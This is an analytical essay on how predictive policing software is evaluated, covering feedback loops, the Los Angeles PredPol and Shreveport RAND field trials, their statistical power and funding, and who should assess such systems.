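# Independent assessment of algorithmic policing and public reporting of its effects

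## What predictive policing does and what an independent assessor would measure

Predictive policing uses software and past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, so that police can act first. Police were making such guesses long before they had the software. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist who joined the police some forty years ago, recalled sergeants sending extra officers to streets they thought were crime-prone. He was speaking at a two-day workshop in June 2024 held by the US National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the federal government. *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) is the National Academies' short record of the workshop.

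In the late 2000s William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasts. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to build models, according to Jillian Snider's account of both efforts in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. By 2014, 38 per cent of the departments in one national survey used predictive policing tools, and 70 per cent expected to adopt them within two to five years, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. *Stuck in a Pattern* (Robinson and Koepke, 2016), a report for Upturn, a Washington group of technologists and policy analysts, found that at least 20 of the 50 largest US police forces had used a system and at least 11 more were exploring one. Most of the forces using a system had no apparent policy governing it.

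The term "predictive policing" has since gone out of fashion, and police now tend to speak of "data-driven" or "precision" policing. Jim Bueermann, a retired police chief, told the workshop that forecasts may soon be built into the ordinary case-management software that forces buy, so a force could use them without having decided to.

### From a crime record to an arrest

A place-based forecast marks small areas on a map for extra patrol. It starts from police records. A resident calls to report a burglary, or an officer on patrol sees a drug sale, and either way an entry with the type, time and place of the offence goes into the force's database. The software looks for patterns in these entries. PredPol, a company that two professors founded, borrowed its pattern from seismology: a crime, like an earthquake, raises the chance of aftershocks in the same area for a while. Ensign, Friedler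 and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\lambda_r(t)$ is the crime rate that the model expects in area $r$ at time $t$, and $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. The sum runs over earlier crimes recorded there, at times $t_i$. Each of these sets off $\theta$ further crimes on average, so with $\theta = 0.2$, five burglaries lead to one more. The effect fades at rate $\omega$. The formula has no term for race or income.

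Officers receive a map for their shift that marks the highest-scoring areas as boxes 500 feet on a side, and they pass through these boxes when they can. Police call the time they spend there the dosage. Officers largely decide what to do in a box. They may only drive through, or they may stop somebody, and a stop can end in an arrest. Any offence they find becomes a new record, which the software counts when it draws the next map.

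A person-based score is a number or rank for how likely an individual is to commit or suffer violence. It is again based mostly on police data: arrests, convictions, police records of gang membership, and the names of people arrested alongside the person. Chicago's list of people likely to shoot or be shot is the best-known case. Some products also use data from outside the police. Robinson and Koepke describe one, Beware, that used commercial data brokers' information to assign people a colour-coded threat level. They could not establish from published sources what the level was meant to measure.

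Officers can use a score in very different ways, some of which Scott Mourtgos of the Salt Lake City police listed at the workshop. In focused deterrence, police and community partners offer a high-risk person a choice between help from social services and closer police attention. Other forces keep a list of "prolific offenders" and visit or watch the people on it. An officer may also receive a threat score just before meeting someone, and Mourtgos warned that this advance notice could itself escalate the meeting, even to the use of force. A visit or stop can also leave a record, which raises the person's score if the score counts police contacts.

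### Possible effects and the data that would show them

Police forces buy predictive systems to reduce crime and use officers' time better. The systems may also lead to more stops and arrests, bring innocent people under suspicion, reduce residents' trust in the police, and distort the records everyone uses to judge the results. Each effect appears in different data, most of which the force holds.

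| Possible effect | Data that would show it | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Less crime | Crime reports and emergency calls; surveys of victims; hospital admissions for injuries from violence | The force; statistical agencies; hospitals |
| Better use of officers | Vehicle location logs, shift rosters, response times | The force |
| More stops and arrests | Stop and arrest records with place, time and race | The force; for arrests, also the courts |
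| Wrongful suspicion | The list of scored people, and what became of each: no charge, dropped charge, acquittal, conviction | The force; prosecutors; courts |
| Lost trust | Repeated surveys of residents and crime victims; complaints | Complaints bodies, universities, often nobody |
| Distorted records | A mark on every record for whether a resident reported the offence or an officer found it | The force, if it keeps such a mark |

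Crime reports are the weakest of these measures, although nearly every evaluation relies on them. Robinson and Koepke cite the US government's survey of crime victims, which found that between 2006 and 2010 people did not report 52 per cent of violent crimes and 60 per cent of household property crimes to the police. Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at George Mason University, also pointed out at the workshop that people who come to trust the police report more crime, so a successful programme may appear to be failing.

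Trust is even harder to measure from the data. None of the systems Robinson and Koepke examined tracked all police use of coercion, and none, as far as they could tell, regularly included the views of victims or residents.

### Four kinds of study

A study of *forecast accuracy* compares a forecast with later records. This is by far the most common kind of study, and it needs only old data and a computer. Lee, Bradford and Posch (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, reviewed 161 studies of place-based systems. Of these, 155 used past data and dealt mainly with accuracy. The other six tested forecasts in the field and found effects ranging from none to moderate.

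A *process evaluation* checks whether the force carried out the programme as designed, including whether officers went to the predicted boxes, how long they stayed and what they did there. Without it, nobody can tell whether a programme failed because the idea was bad or because officers did not follow the predictions.

An *outcome evaluation* tests whether the programme changed something, such as crime or arrests, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it from a control group, which is a set of comparable places or people without the programme. In one of Lee's six field studies, from 2011, police used crime and health service records to decide where to put officers and cameras. Woundings in police records then rose from 54 to 82 per 100,000 people, but in the comparison areas they rose from 54 to 114. Without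 the comparison, the programme would have looked like a failure. Hospital admissions for violence, which police do not record, fell from 7 to 5 while those in the comparison areas rose from 5 to 8.

A *rights audit* reviews whether a system's rules and use respect privacy, equality and due process. Auditors check who can be put on a list, and whether those people can find out or get off it. Much of the argument over equality is about the benchmark, the figure to which a share or rate is compared. Suppose a group makes up 20 per cent of a city's residents, 45 per cent of the people police arrest and 45 per cent of the people on a risk list. The list looks even-handed compared with arrests but lopsided compared with residents. Arrests are the more flattering benchmark for the force, which made those arrests itself. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the workshop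 that at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness exist and that no system can satisfy all of them at once.

An assessor who does only one of these studies can easily mislead readers, and the accuracy study alone misleads most often. If the software marks ten street blocks for Tuesday night and burglars strike in six of them, the forecast was good, but the police prevented none of those six burglaries. If patrols had instead frightened burglars away from all ten blocks, the forecast would have scored zero because the patrols worked.

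The effect of a forecast depends largely on what officers do with it. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and his colleagues randomly assigned police districts to different responses to crime forecasts. Some districts only told officers where the forecast areas were, some sent an unmarked car there, and others sent a marked one. Property crime was 31 per cent lower where the marked cars went, but violent crime did not change under any of the responses. Motherboard reported that several police departments around San Francisco had independently come to doubt that the software would help them prevent crime, even if it could predict it. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, calls the gap between a machine's output and an officer's response the "handoff problem". In Newark, New Jersey, a university project showed residents maps of where gun violence was concentrated, and the residents interviewed shopkeepers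 and customers to work out what might be drawing it there. The project put up street lights, and some kinds of violent crime fell. It did not use patrols, but without a control group one cannot say how much the lights contributed.

### The feedback loop

In a feedback loop, patrols find more crime where commanders send them, and the records of that crime lead commanders to send them back. Simple arithmetic is enough to demonstrate this effect.

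In a simplified example, two districts, A and B, have equal amounts of crime, and residents of each report 10 crimes a week. Each day the police send their one spare patrol to the district with more records, where it finds one offence that nobody would have reported. By chance, A starts one record ahead, so the patrol goes there on the first day. The offence it finds puts A further ahead, so the patrol goes there every day after that. A gains 17 records a week and B gains 10. After ten weeks A has 1 + 100 + 70 = 171 records and B has 100. Anyone relying on the records would conclude that 63 per cent of the crime is in A, although the two districts still have equal amounts. If B had started one record ahead, the figures would be reversed.

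This system would get a perfect score in an accuracy study, because each week it forecasts more records in A and A then has more records. The fault is visible only if the assessor separates the 70 offences that the patrol found from those that residents reported, which leaves 101 against 100. The earthquake model does not have this problem when it forecasts earthquakes because, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) explains, drawing on the journalist Caroline Haskins, "you have seismographs everywhere", whereas police records come from where police have been.

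Kristian Lum and William Isaac first demonstrated the loop for predictive policing in 2016. They ran PredPol's published method on 2010 reports of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data. The method kept selecting the same neighbourhoods for policing, largely poor and minority ones, well out of proportion to estimated drug use. Lum, who led the policing project at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation in San Francisco, gives a short account in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016).

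People objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests, but Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were also crime reports. A better objection is that PredPol left drug offences out of its forecasts to keep officers' discretion out of the data. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford accept this in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, but argue that discretion remains because officers also decide whether to record a fight or a theft as a crime. This seems right, but the size of the effect for burglary or car theft is still unknown, and the Oakland simulation cannot measure it.

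Ensign and colleagues proved a result about this feedback loop using a model in which an urn holds red and black balls, one colour for each of two districts. Each day somebody draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When the two districts have equal crime, the mix of colours settles at a random value that depends on the balls the urn started with, so the mix doesn't show that the districts are equal. When crime differs even slightly, say a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on a visit to one district and 11 per cent in the other, every patrol eventually goes to the second.

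Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not remove it. For the two Oakland districts with the most records, the estimated rates of drug use would justify sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first. If the model learns only from offences that officers find, that share rises to 100 per cent. If it gives equal weight to residents' reports, the paper's formula gives about 60 per cent. The result also depends on how patrols are sent out. In the example of A and B, the patrol always goes to the district with more records. If its chance of visiting a district instead matched that district's share of the records, the steady 10 reports a week from each would slowly draw A's share back towards half. An assessor therefore needs to see the rule for sending out patrols as well as the forecasting code, and that rule often belongs to the force rather than the vendor.

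A force can correct the forecasts by discarding some of the offences that officers find before the software learns from them. If police go to one district 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the force discards 90 per cent of the offences they find in the first and 10 per cent of those they find in the second. In simulation, this brought PredPol's forecasts back to around the true rates. The correction assumes that the offences officers find, and residents' reports where the software uses them, both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and warn that the correction might stop working if the assumption fails.

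*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared forecasting software with hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling wherever past crime was densest. Hot spots policing had much the same bias. The software was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the less fair of the two in a longer simulation. When two of the models were trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the extra officers drifted towards White neighbourhoods. The Oakland results gave no reason to expect this, which is a good argument for testing each city separately.

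The evidence above all comes from simulations. In *Predictive Policing*, Meijer and Wessels (2019) reviewed the research and found studies for and against an effect on crime, but no empirical evidence for the harms that critics describe. Richardson and colleagues examined thirteen US jurisdictions that had used forecasting systems and had a record of unlawful or biased policing. Nine appear to have fed their systems data from the years of misconduct. This establishes a risk of harm in those nine places, but measuring the harm would require each force's own logs.

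### Inside or outside the force

An independent assessor is a person or body that measures a system's effects and does not answer to the police force that uses it or the firm that sells it. The assessor may be a university team, a national auditor or an inspector general (an official who investigates a public agency and reports to someone other than its head).

Without an independent assessor, the job of finding any harm done by a predictive policing tool falls to the police force, which holds the data, chose the tool and has to answer for the result. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (Selbst, 2018) argues that a department judged on crime control has no reason to spend money investigating discrimination. It also cites a finding by Robinson and Koepke that by 2016 only two scholarly evaluations of predictive policing came from people with no financial or reputational interest in the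 outcome. Forces do not always understand the tools they buy, because vendors often keep their methods secret even from customers. In crime prevention generally, evaluators close to a programme tend to report larger effects, although *Can Disciplined Passion Overcome the Cynical View?* (Welsh, Braga and Hollis-Peel, 2012) found no such link across 42 studies of police programmes.

That last result is the one that concerns police directly, and it suggests that a skilled researcher working closely with a force can still report honestly. An insider also knows which database fields officers fill in carelessly and what they actually do on patrol, which an outsider may take a year to learn. Outsiders cost more, the force can refuse them the data, and they can be biased too if they hope to find failure. Bueermann suggested at the workshop that police copy fire departments and employ somebody inside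 whose job is to ask whether a practice is effective, just or harmful.

Whether an insider or an outsider should assess predictive policing depends on the type of study. For a process evaluation, an insider's knowledge probably matters more than an outsider's distance. A rights audit examines whether the force has wronged people, so a report the force wrote about itself would be hard to believe. Outcome evaluations fall between the two, and for them access to raw data and freedom to publish may matter more than who employs the researcher.

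### Impact statements before purchase

Selbst, a legal scholar, proposed requiring police to produce "algorithmic impact statements", which would provide information without waiting for an outside assessor. He modeled them on the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 US law that requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A police department that wanted forecasting software would first have to compare the reasonable alternatives, always including buying nothing. It would explain the design choices in each and measure how well each works and how unequally it affects different groups. The department would then name its preferred option and explain how it would reduce the harm.

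The public would comment twice, first on what the study should cover and then on the draft, and the department would have to answer the comments. Courts could review the final decision, and Selbst wants them to look at its substance as well as its paperwork. He insists that the study be done before the department buys the system, because afterward the person who would have to recommend dropping it is probably the one who bought it.

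He expects the objection that this would cost too much for small forces, which make up most of those in the United States. He replies that the cost is partly intended, since departments buy such tools without thinking because they are cheap. He adds that a town with ten officers hardly needs a crime forecast, and that states could share the expense for the rest. He also admits that a statement written only once goes out of date as the software and the city change. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), at the AI Now Institute in New York, later proposed a similar scheme for all public agencies, with a period for due-process challenges and a duty to renew the assessment.

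Both schemes begin with the agency assessing itself. In Selbst's, the outsiders are commenters and judges, who depend largely on the department's own measurements. Reisman and colleagues would also give outside researchers and auditors access to a system once it is in use, so that they could track its effects themselves.

### What the workshop asked for

The full proceedings, the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), contain individual speakers' opinions and no joint recommendations, but many of the speakers wanted someone outside the police to examine these systems. Redmiles wanted buyers to write external audits into their contracts, along with lasting access for uninvited researchers and journalists. She argued that the software claims to predict crime but can be checked only against arrests, which include people wrongly arrested and leave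 out everyone the police missed. Rashida Richardson, lead author of *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, wanted federal grants to require public evaluations both before and after a force adopts a system.

Shakeer Rahman of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles campaign group, argued in the National Academies proceedings that weighing the costs and benefits of such tools is a political question that should not be left to technical experts. Volunteers had used public records to uncover the facts about their own city's programmes. Freddy Martinez of Lucy Parsons Labs in Chicago noted that residents of high-crime neighbourhoods, whom police say they are protecting, often have the most detailed criticisms. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center presented seven questions for any police force considering a purchase, including whether the data carry historical bias, whether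 a third party has audited the technology, and whether a simpler solution exists.

Several speakers in the closing discussion, including the economist Jens Ludwig and the workshop's chair, David Weisburd, wanted a body like the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the evidence for a medicine before it can be sold. The comparison only partly fits. A medicine is the same in every town, but the effect of a forecast depends on what officers do with it, as Renée Cummings of the University of Virginia observed: a prediction that leads to better lighting carries little risk, while one that leads to unlawful searches carries a great deal. A national agency could test accuracy and reject the worst products, but someone would still have to measure the effects locally.

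Philip Lukens, a former police chief, asked that any such requirement be weighed against the urgency of a threat. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out in the National Academies discussion that data-driven policing records a great deal about the police themselves, such as how often they stop residents of a given neighbourhood. These records could make the burdens of policing measurable for the first time, but only if independent researchers or oversight bodies can access them.

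### Five questions for every case

Forces, courts, auditors and campaigners in several countries have by now produced assessments of very different kinds. Five questions make them comparable.

- **Who appointed the assessor?** A chief who picks the evaluator can also decline to pick one again.
- **Who paid?** The money may come from the force, the vendor, a research council or a legislature, and an assessor who hopes for the next contract has a reason to be gentle.
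- **What data could it see?** Crime totals will support a rough outcome evaluation. Wrongful suspicion shows up only in records about individuals, and the feedback loop only in records that separate what residents reported from what officers found.
- **Who could read the result?** A report that stays in the chief's office may improve the programme, but it gives a city council nothing to vote on and a person on a list nothing to appeal with.
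- **What changed?** The force may have ended the programme, altered it, renamed it or carried on. A change that follows a report need not be due to it, since budgets, lawsuits and elections also end programmes.

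## Field trials in Los Angeles and Shreveport, run by inventors and by outsiders

In 2012, police in Los Angeles and Shreveport, Louisiana, were both running randomised trials of place-based crime forecasts. The Los Angeles trial tested PredPol's method, and PredPol's founders helped to design it and write up the results. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported that patrols guided by the algorithm cut crime by 7.4 per cent. The Shreveport police built their own forecasting model, and RAND, a non-profit research institute, assessed it. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime.

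The two results disagree less than they seem to, though inventors may well overstate how well their inventions work. The 7.4 per cent does not measure what most readers would assume, and the Shreveport trial was too small to find an effect of that size.

### How Los Angeles chose the day's map

The Los Angeles trial covered three police divisions (Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest) for five to eight months each between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, a police crime analyst marked 20 boxes on a map where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from a vehicle. PredPol's earthquake formula placed another 20 on a separate map, using the past year's reports of the same crimes. Once both maps were finished, a random number generator chose which one officers would get for the next 24 hours. The maps looked alike, and no officer or commander knew which kind they had. Officers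 went to the boxes when they had time and logged their arrival and departure on the car's computer.

This is a good design. The same officers worked the same streets in both arms of the trial, over 510 days in all. The researchers also counted crime across whole divisions, so burglaries that moved just outside a box would still be counted. The main weakness is that a patrol might still deter burglars the next day, when the other map was in use, which would blur any difference between the maps. Mohler and colleagues thought the risk small, since earlier research suggested that a patrol's effect fades within about two hours.

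The algorithm's forecasts were clearly more accurate than the analyst's. In Southwest, the researchers checked each map on the days when officers did not have it. The algorithm's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent, while boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 per cent. In two divisions of Kent Police in England, where officers never received either map, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8 per cent of the target crimes in one division and 6.8 per cent in the other, compared with 6.8 and 4.0 per cent for the analyst's.

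The Southwest analyst was a weak comparison, though, and did no better than a plain map of the past week's crimes. Only 27 per cent of the analyst's boxes stayed in the same place from one day to the next, and 3 per cent were still there a month later. The algorithm kept 97 per cent of its boxes in place from one day to the next and 62 per cent after a month. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from staying on blocks with chronic crime, which a map of the past year's crimes would also have marked. The field trial did not include such a map. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which statistical models predicted crime in old data better than ordinary hot spot maps, but that work tested only accuracy, without patrols.

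### What the 7.4 per cent measures

Most readers would take a 7.4 per cent reduction to mean that there was 7.4 per cent less crime on the algorithm's days than on the analysts' days. In fact the figure comes from fitting a straight line to crimes per day against the minutes that officers spent in the boxes:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu_j + \beta_k X_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is the number of target crimes in division $j$ on day $i$, and $X_{ij}$ is the total minutes of patrol in that day's boxes. The term $\mu_j$ is the crime expected in the division if no officer entered any box, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. The researchers estimated $\beta_k$, the change in crime for each extra minute of patrol, separately for each kind of map.

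On the algorithm's days the slope was −0.000978, or about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol. Officers spent an average of 31 minutes a day in each box, which implies 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division. That is 7.4 per cent of the 58.17 crimes a week expected without patrols. The 7.4 per cent therefore compares an average day with a hypothetical day on which nobody patrolled the boxes. The same calculation gives a fall of 3.5 per cent for the analysts' maps, which was not statistically significant.

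This does not show that the algorithm beat the analysts. The gap between the two slopes is 0.51 crimes per 1,000 minutes, and its standard error is about 0.67 when calculated from those Mohler and colleagues give for each slope, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large. George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who both worked on the trial paper, later conceded the point in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), writing that the precision was "insufficient to conclude" that the algorithm had reduced crime more. Yet the opening paragraph of that 2018 paper credits algorithmic methods with doubling the amount of crime prevented.

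It does not quite follow that the patrols cut crime either. The map was random, but the time officers spent in the boxes depended on how busy they were. Officers probably have less time for the boxes on days with more crime, in which case the line would slope downwards even if the patrols deterred nobody. This distortion should affect both kinds of day about equally, so the comparison between maps is more trustworthy than either slope on its own. The patrol times also depend on the officers' logs. Purves, Davis and Gilbert report in *5 Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* that a later review by the inspector general for the Los Angeles police found that officers had recorded their time in PredPol's boxes inconsistently.

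A simpler test compares crime on the two kinds of day. Mohler and colleagues don't make this comparison, but anyone can make it from the crime counts they give for their accuracy tests.

| Division | Algorithm's map: days | Crimes | Crimes per day | Analyst's map: days | Crimes | Crimes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 346 | 5.58 | 62 | 347 | 5.60 |
| North Hollywood | 70 | 611 | 8.73 | 82 | 732 | 8.93 |
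| Southwest | 117 | 981 | 8.38 | 117 | 986 | 8.43 |

In the three divisions combined, crime was about 1 per cent lower on the algorithm's days, with a margin of error of roughly 6 per cent. The algorithm may have had a modest advantage over the analysts or no advantage.

The paper also projects savings of $17.3 million a year if all of Los Angeles used the algorithm's boxes, counting victims' losses as well as police and court costs. This estimate, too, is relative to no patrol in the boxes. By the same method, the analysts' maps would save $8.2 million. The case for buying the software therefore depends on the remaining $9.1 million, which comes from a difference between slopes that could easily be due to chance.

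The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy at George Mason University rates the Los Angeles trial "Very Rigorous" and "Effective" in *Micro Places*, part of its catalogue of policing research. Police chiefs are more likely to see a rating like this than a study's regression results.

### Arrests in the boxes

In the 2018 paper, Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the algorithm had led to racially biased arrests. They compared arrests on the algorithm's days with those on the analysts' days, both across whole divisions and inside the boxes, and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. The number of arrests was also about the same across whole divisions, but inside the boxes it was nearly twice as high on the algorithm's days.

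| People arrested inside the boxes, all three divisions | Analysts' days | Algorithm's days |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 182 |
| Latino | 67 | 112 |
| White | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

(Brantingham and colleagues scaled up the North Hollywood arrests on the algorithm's days, because that division had fewer of them.)

Black and Latino people made up 88 per cent of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 90 per cent in the algorithm's. But the analysts used the same police records as the algorithm, so the similar shares show only that the algorithm was no worse than existing practice. Brantingham and colleagues say their results do not show whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

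The number of arrests is also small. The Black share of arrests in the boxes rose from 49 to 56 per cent, a change that was not statistically significant. But with 169 arrests in one group and 326 in the other, a test would reliably detect only shifts of about 13 percentage points or more, so it would usually miss a real rise of seven points.

The doubling of arrests could mean that officers made arrests that would not otherwise have happened, or that the algorithm put its boxes on blocks where police make many arrests anyway. Counting arrests in the algorithm's boxes on days when officers had the analyst's map, and so had no instruction to go to those boxes, would help show which. If arrests there were just as common on those days, the patrols did not add any. The researchers had these unused boxes for Southwest and had used them to check accuracy, but the 2018 paper does not report arrests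 in them.

Brantingham and colleagues instead divided arrests by recorded crimes. The ratio was about the same for both maps in North Hollywood and Southwest, and lower in the algorithm's boxes in Foothill, at 8.5 against 14.9 per cent. They took this as evidence that the extra arrests reflected extra crime. The argument works if residents reported the crimes, but the count covers every type of crime in the police database. If it includes offences that officers found themselves, heavier patrols would raise both arrests and recorded crimes, and the ratio could stay flat however many extra arrests the patrols caused.

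The study's most serious omission is that it had no data on stops, searches or other police contacts that did not end in arrest. Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which about 24,000, or 1.6 per cent, are arrests. Brantingham and colleagues thought it improbable that stops and searches had risen while arrests across the division had not, but an officer can easily stop ten more people without arresting any of them. The trial also could not detect a feedback loop, because whatever officers found on an algorithm day went into the same database that the analysts consulted the next morning, so any distortion would have affected both arms.

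In the journal version, Brantingham and colleagues disclose that Mohler and Brantingham were directors of PredPol as well as co-founders. When Purves and colleagues reviewed the literature several years later, the study was the only published one they could find on PredPol's effect on arrests by race.

### The Shreveport trial

The Shreveport police wanted to prevent clusters of property crime instead of reacting to them. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) paid for a year of planning and then for a trial, which ran for 29 weeks from 4 June to 21 December 2012. The force chose six of its 13 districts, four with high crime and two with medium crime. It randomly assigned half the districts in each group to receive forecasts, while the other half carried on as before.

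The model was simpler than PredPol's. Police analysts ran a regression that gave each 400-foot square a probability of having at least one property crime in the coming month. It used recent property crimes, calls about disorder, vandalism, juvenile arrests, and whether people on probation or parole lived there. The map showed squares with a probability above 60 per cent in red and those between 40 and 60 per cent in orange. When the force checked the model against the second half of 2011, only about a quarter of the red squares had a crime in a given month. The probabilities were therefore far too high, although the red squares contained 25 per cent of all the property crime.

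Both groups of districts paid officers overtime to work in small areas. The forecast districts sent them to the coloured squares, and the others sent them to places with recent clusters of crime. Like the Los Angeles trial, this one compared two ways of choosing where to patrol.

Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the forecast districts and by about 24 in the others, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 53.6, so the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a third less crime to a quarter more.

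RAND also did a process evaluation, using interviews, focus groups and ride-alongs, and found that the police had not really carried out the programme they planned. They were supposed to hold monthly meetings to agree on a common strategy for the marked squares, but the meetings never took place and the commanders chose their own strategies. In two of the forecast districts, which shared a commander, officers patrolled in pairs, ignored routine calls, and stopped people for minor violations to gather information about burglaries. In the third, officers patrolled alone, also answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy.

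Overtime on the programme also fell, from 1,316 hours in July to 410 in September, and the monthly figure never recovered. Commanders blamed leave, illness and injuries, more attractive overtime elsewhere, and a shortage of cars with air conditioning. Some officers who looked at a new map during a ride-along said they already knew where the hot spots were. They were probably right, since the marked squares hardly changed from month to month.

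Over the first four months, crime in the two districts under the more energetic commander fell 35 per cent relative to their matched districts, a statistically significant result. RAND reported it but urged caution. The researchers had run 18 such tests, gaps as large had appeared between the two groups several times in the previous five years, and the trial could not separate the effect of the commander's strategy from that of the extra hours or from chance. Crime in those districts was also still down in September, after the hours had fallen sharply.

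RAND offers three possible reasons for the null result: the trial was too small, the police did not carry out the programme, or the idea does not work. The idea may fail because forecasts add too little to an ordinary crime map, or because a map does not help much if nobody has decided what officers should do when they arrive. The trial does not show which of these explanations is correct. RAND also estimated that the forecast districts spent 6 to 10 per cent less than the others, but the forecast districts had trouble finding officers to work the overtime, so another force may not see the same saving.

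The trial shows even less about the people whom officers stopped. Officers in the forecast districts filled in 786 cards recording interviews with people they thought suspicious, and RAND counted these by district and month. Shreveport had not collected the cards systematically before, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Officers told the researchers that residents had become friendlier and more willing to give tips, which may be true, but the officers' accounts are the only evidence for it.

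### How many crimes a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect. Researchers usually want it to be at least 80 per cent. RAND calculated that the Shreveport trial's power was between 10 and 30 per cent.

A short calculation shows why this is such a common problem. Suppose crimes are independent random events, and that each arm of a trial would have $N$ of them if the programme did nothing. A count of this kind typically varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ through luck alone, and the difference between two such counts varies by about $\sqrt{2N}$. A programme that cuts crime by a fraction $r$ removes $rN$ crimes. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, the difference between the arms must be at least 1.96 times the random variation. For this to happen in four trials out of five, the true effect must be larger still, at about 1.96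 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the variation:

$$rN = 2.8\sqrt{2N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \frac{15.7}{r^2}$$

For a fall of 7.4 per cent, $r$ is 0.074 and $N$ is about 2,900 crimes in each arm. A trial with 400 crimes in each arm would reliably detect only falls of about 20 per cent or more.

The Los Angeles trial had about 2,000 crimes in each arm, enough to detect a difference of about 9 per cent between the algorithm's days and the analysts'. But the researchers' estimates, 7.4 per cent for one map and 3.5 per cent for the other, imply a difference of only about 4 per cent. Detecting that would take around 10,000 crimes in each arm, or a trial five times as long.

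In Shreveport each arm had about 1,000 crimes. The formula suggests that the trial could have detected a fall of 12 or 13 per cent, but RAND put the figure at about 30 per cent. The formula is too optimistic here because the police assigned whole districts to the forecasts, and crime in a district rises and falls for reasons that affect many offences at once, such as one burglar committing a series of break-ins. With only six districts, one unusual district could hide any effect of the maps. PredPol's own theory implies a similar problem for its trials. If crimes set off aftershocks of further crime, they are not independent, and a trial needs more of them. If every five burglaries lead to one more, the variance of a long-run count is about 1.56 times larger, and the number of crimes needed rises from 2,900 to about 4,500.

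Low statistical power also makes positive results less reliable. Only a large difference reaches significance in a small trial, so significant results from small trials tend to overstate the effect. A firm that ran many small trials and publicised only the ones with positive results could make a product that did little look effective.

In its public summary of the Shreveport study, NIJ advises future researchers to increase statistical power by making sure both groups use the same tactics and effort. It also suggests checking whether forecast maps and ordinary hot spot maps send officers to different places, which is easy to do and might make some trials unnecessary. The CEBCP catalogue that called the Los Angeles trial effective lists Shreveport as "Rigorous; No evidence of an effect". A reader could easily take that as evidence of no effect, which the trial did not provide.

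### Bias or better delivery

In crime prevention, evaluators close to a programme tend to report larger effects than outsiders do. There are two usual explanations. The cynical one is that people with a stake in a programme favour it, perhaps without noticing, when they choose what to measure and what to put in the abstract. The kinder one is that inventors make sure a programme is carried out as intended, while outsiders often evaluate a half-hearted version of it.

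The Los Angeles programme ran much better than the one in Shreveport. In Los Angeles, software produced the boxes automatically every morning, and the time officers spent in them rose during the trial in two of the three divisions. In Shreveport, analysts made the maps by hand, and the patrols had dwindled by September. If patrols reduced crime in Los Angeles but not in Shreveport, the difference in how the programmes were run is probably a large part of the reason.

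But better delivery cannot explain an advantage for the algorithm over the analysts, because the analysts' maps reached the same officers in the same form. That advantage depends on comparing each map with no patrol, then contrasting the algorithm's significant result with the analysts' non-significant one. This statistical mistake is common, even among researchers with no financial stake, but here it favoured the product, and five of the seven authors held PredPol stock. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police.

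The paper discloses all of this and reports the counts and standard errors needed to check its conclusion. So the remedy need not exclude inventors from trials of their own products. An outsider could have chosen the main comparison in advance and analysed the data, while the inventors made sure the software worked.

### Who paid, who could see, and what changed

| | Los Angeles | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|
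| Who appointed the assessor? | Nobody outside: the inventors ran the trial with the police | NIJ, which awarded RAND the grant |
| Who paid? | The National Science Foundation and US military research offices | NIJ, which also paid for the programme |
| What data could it see? | Crime and arrest records, officers' logs of time in the boxes; no stops or searches | Crime records, officer hours, interview cards, interviews and ride-alongs |
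| Who could read the result? | Readers of a statistics journal, and anyone who found the free manuscript online | Anyone: RAND published the report free, and NIJ summarised it |
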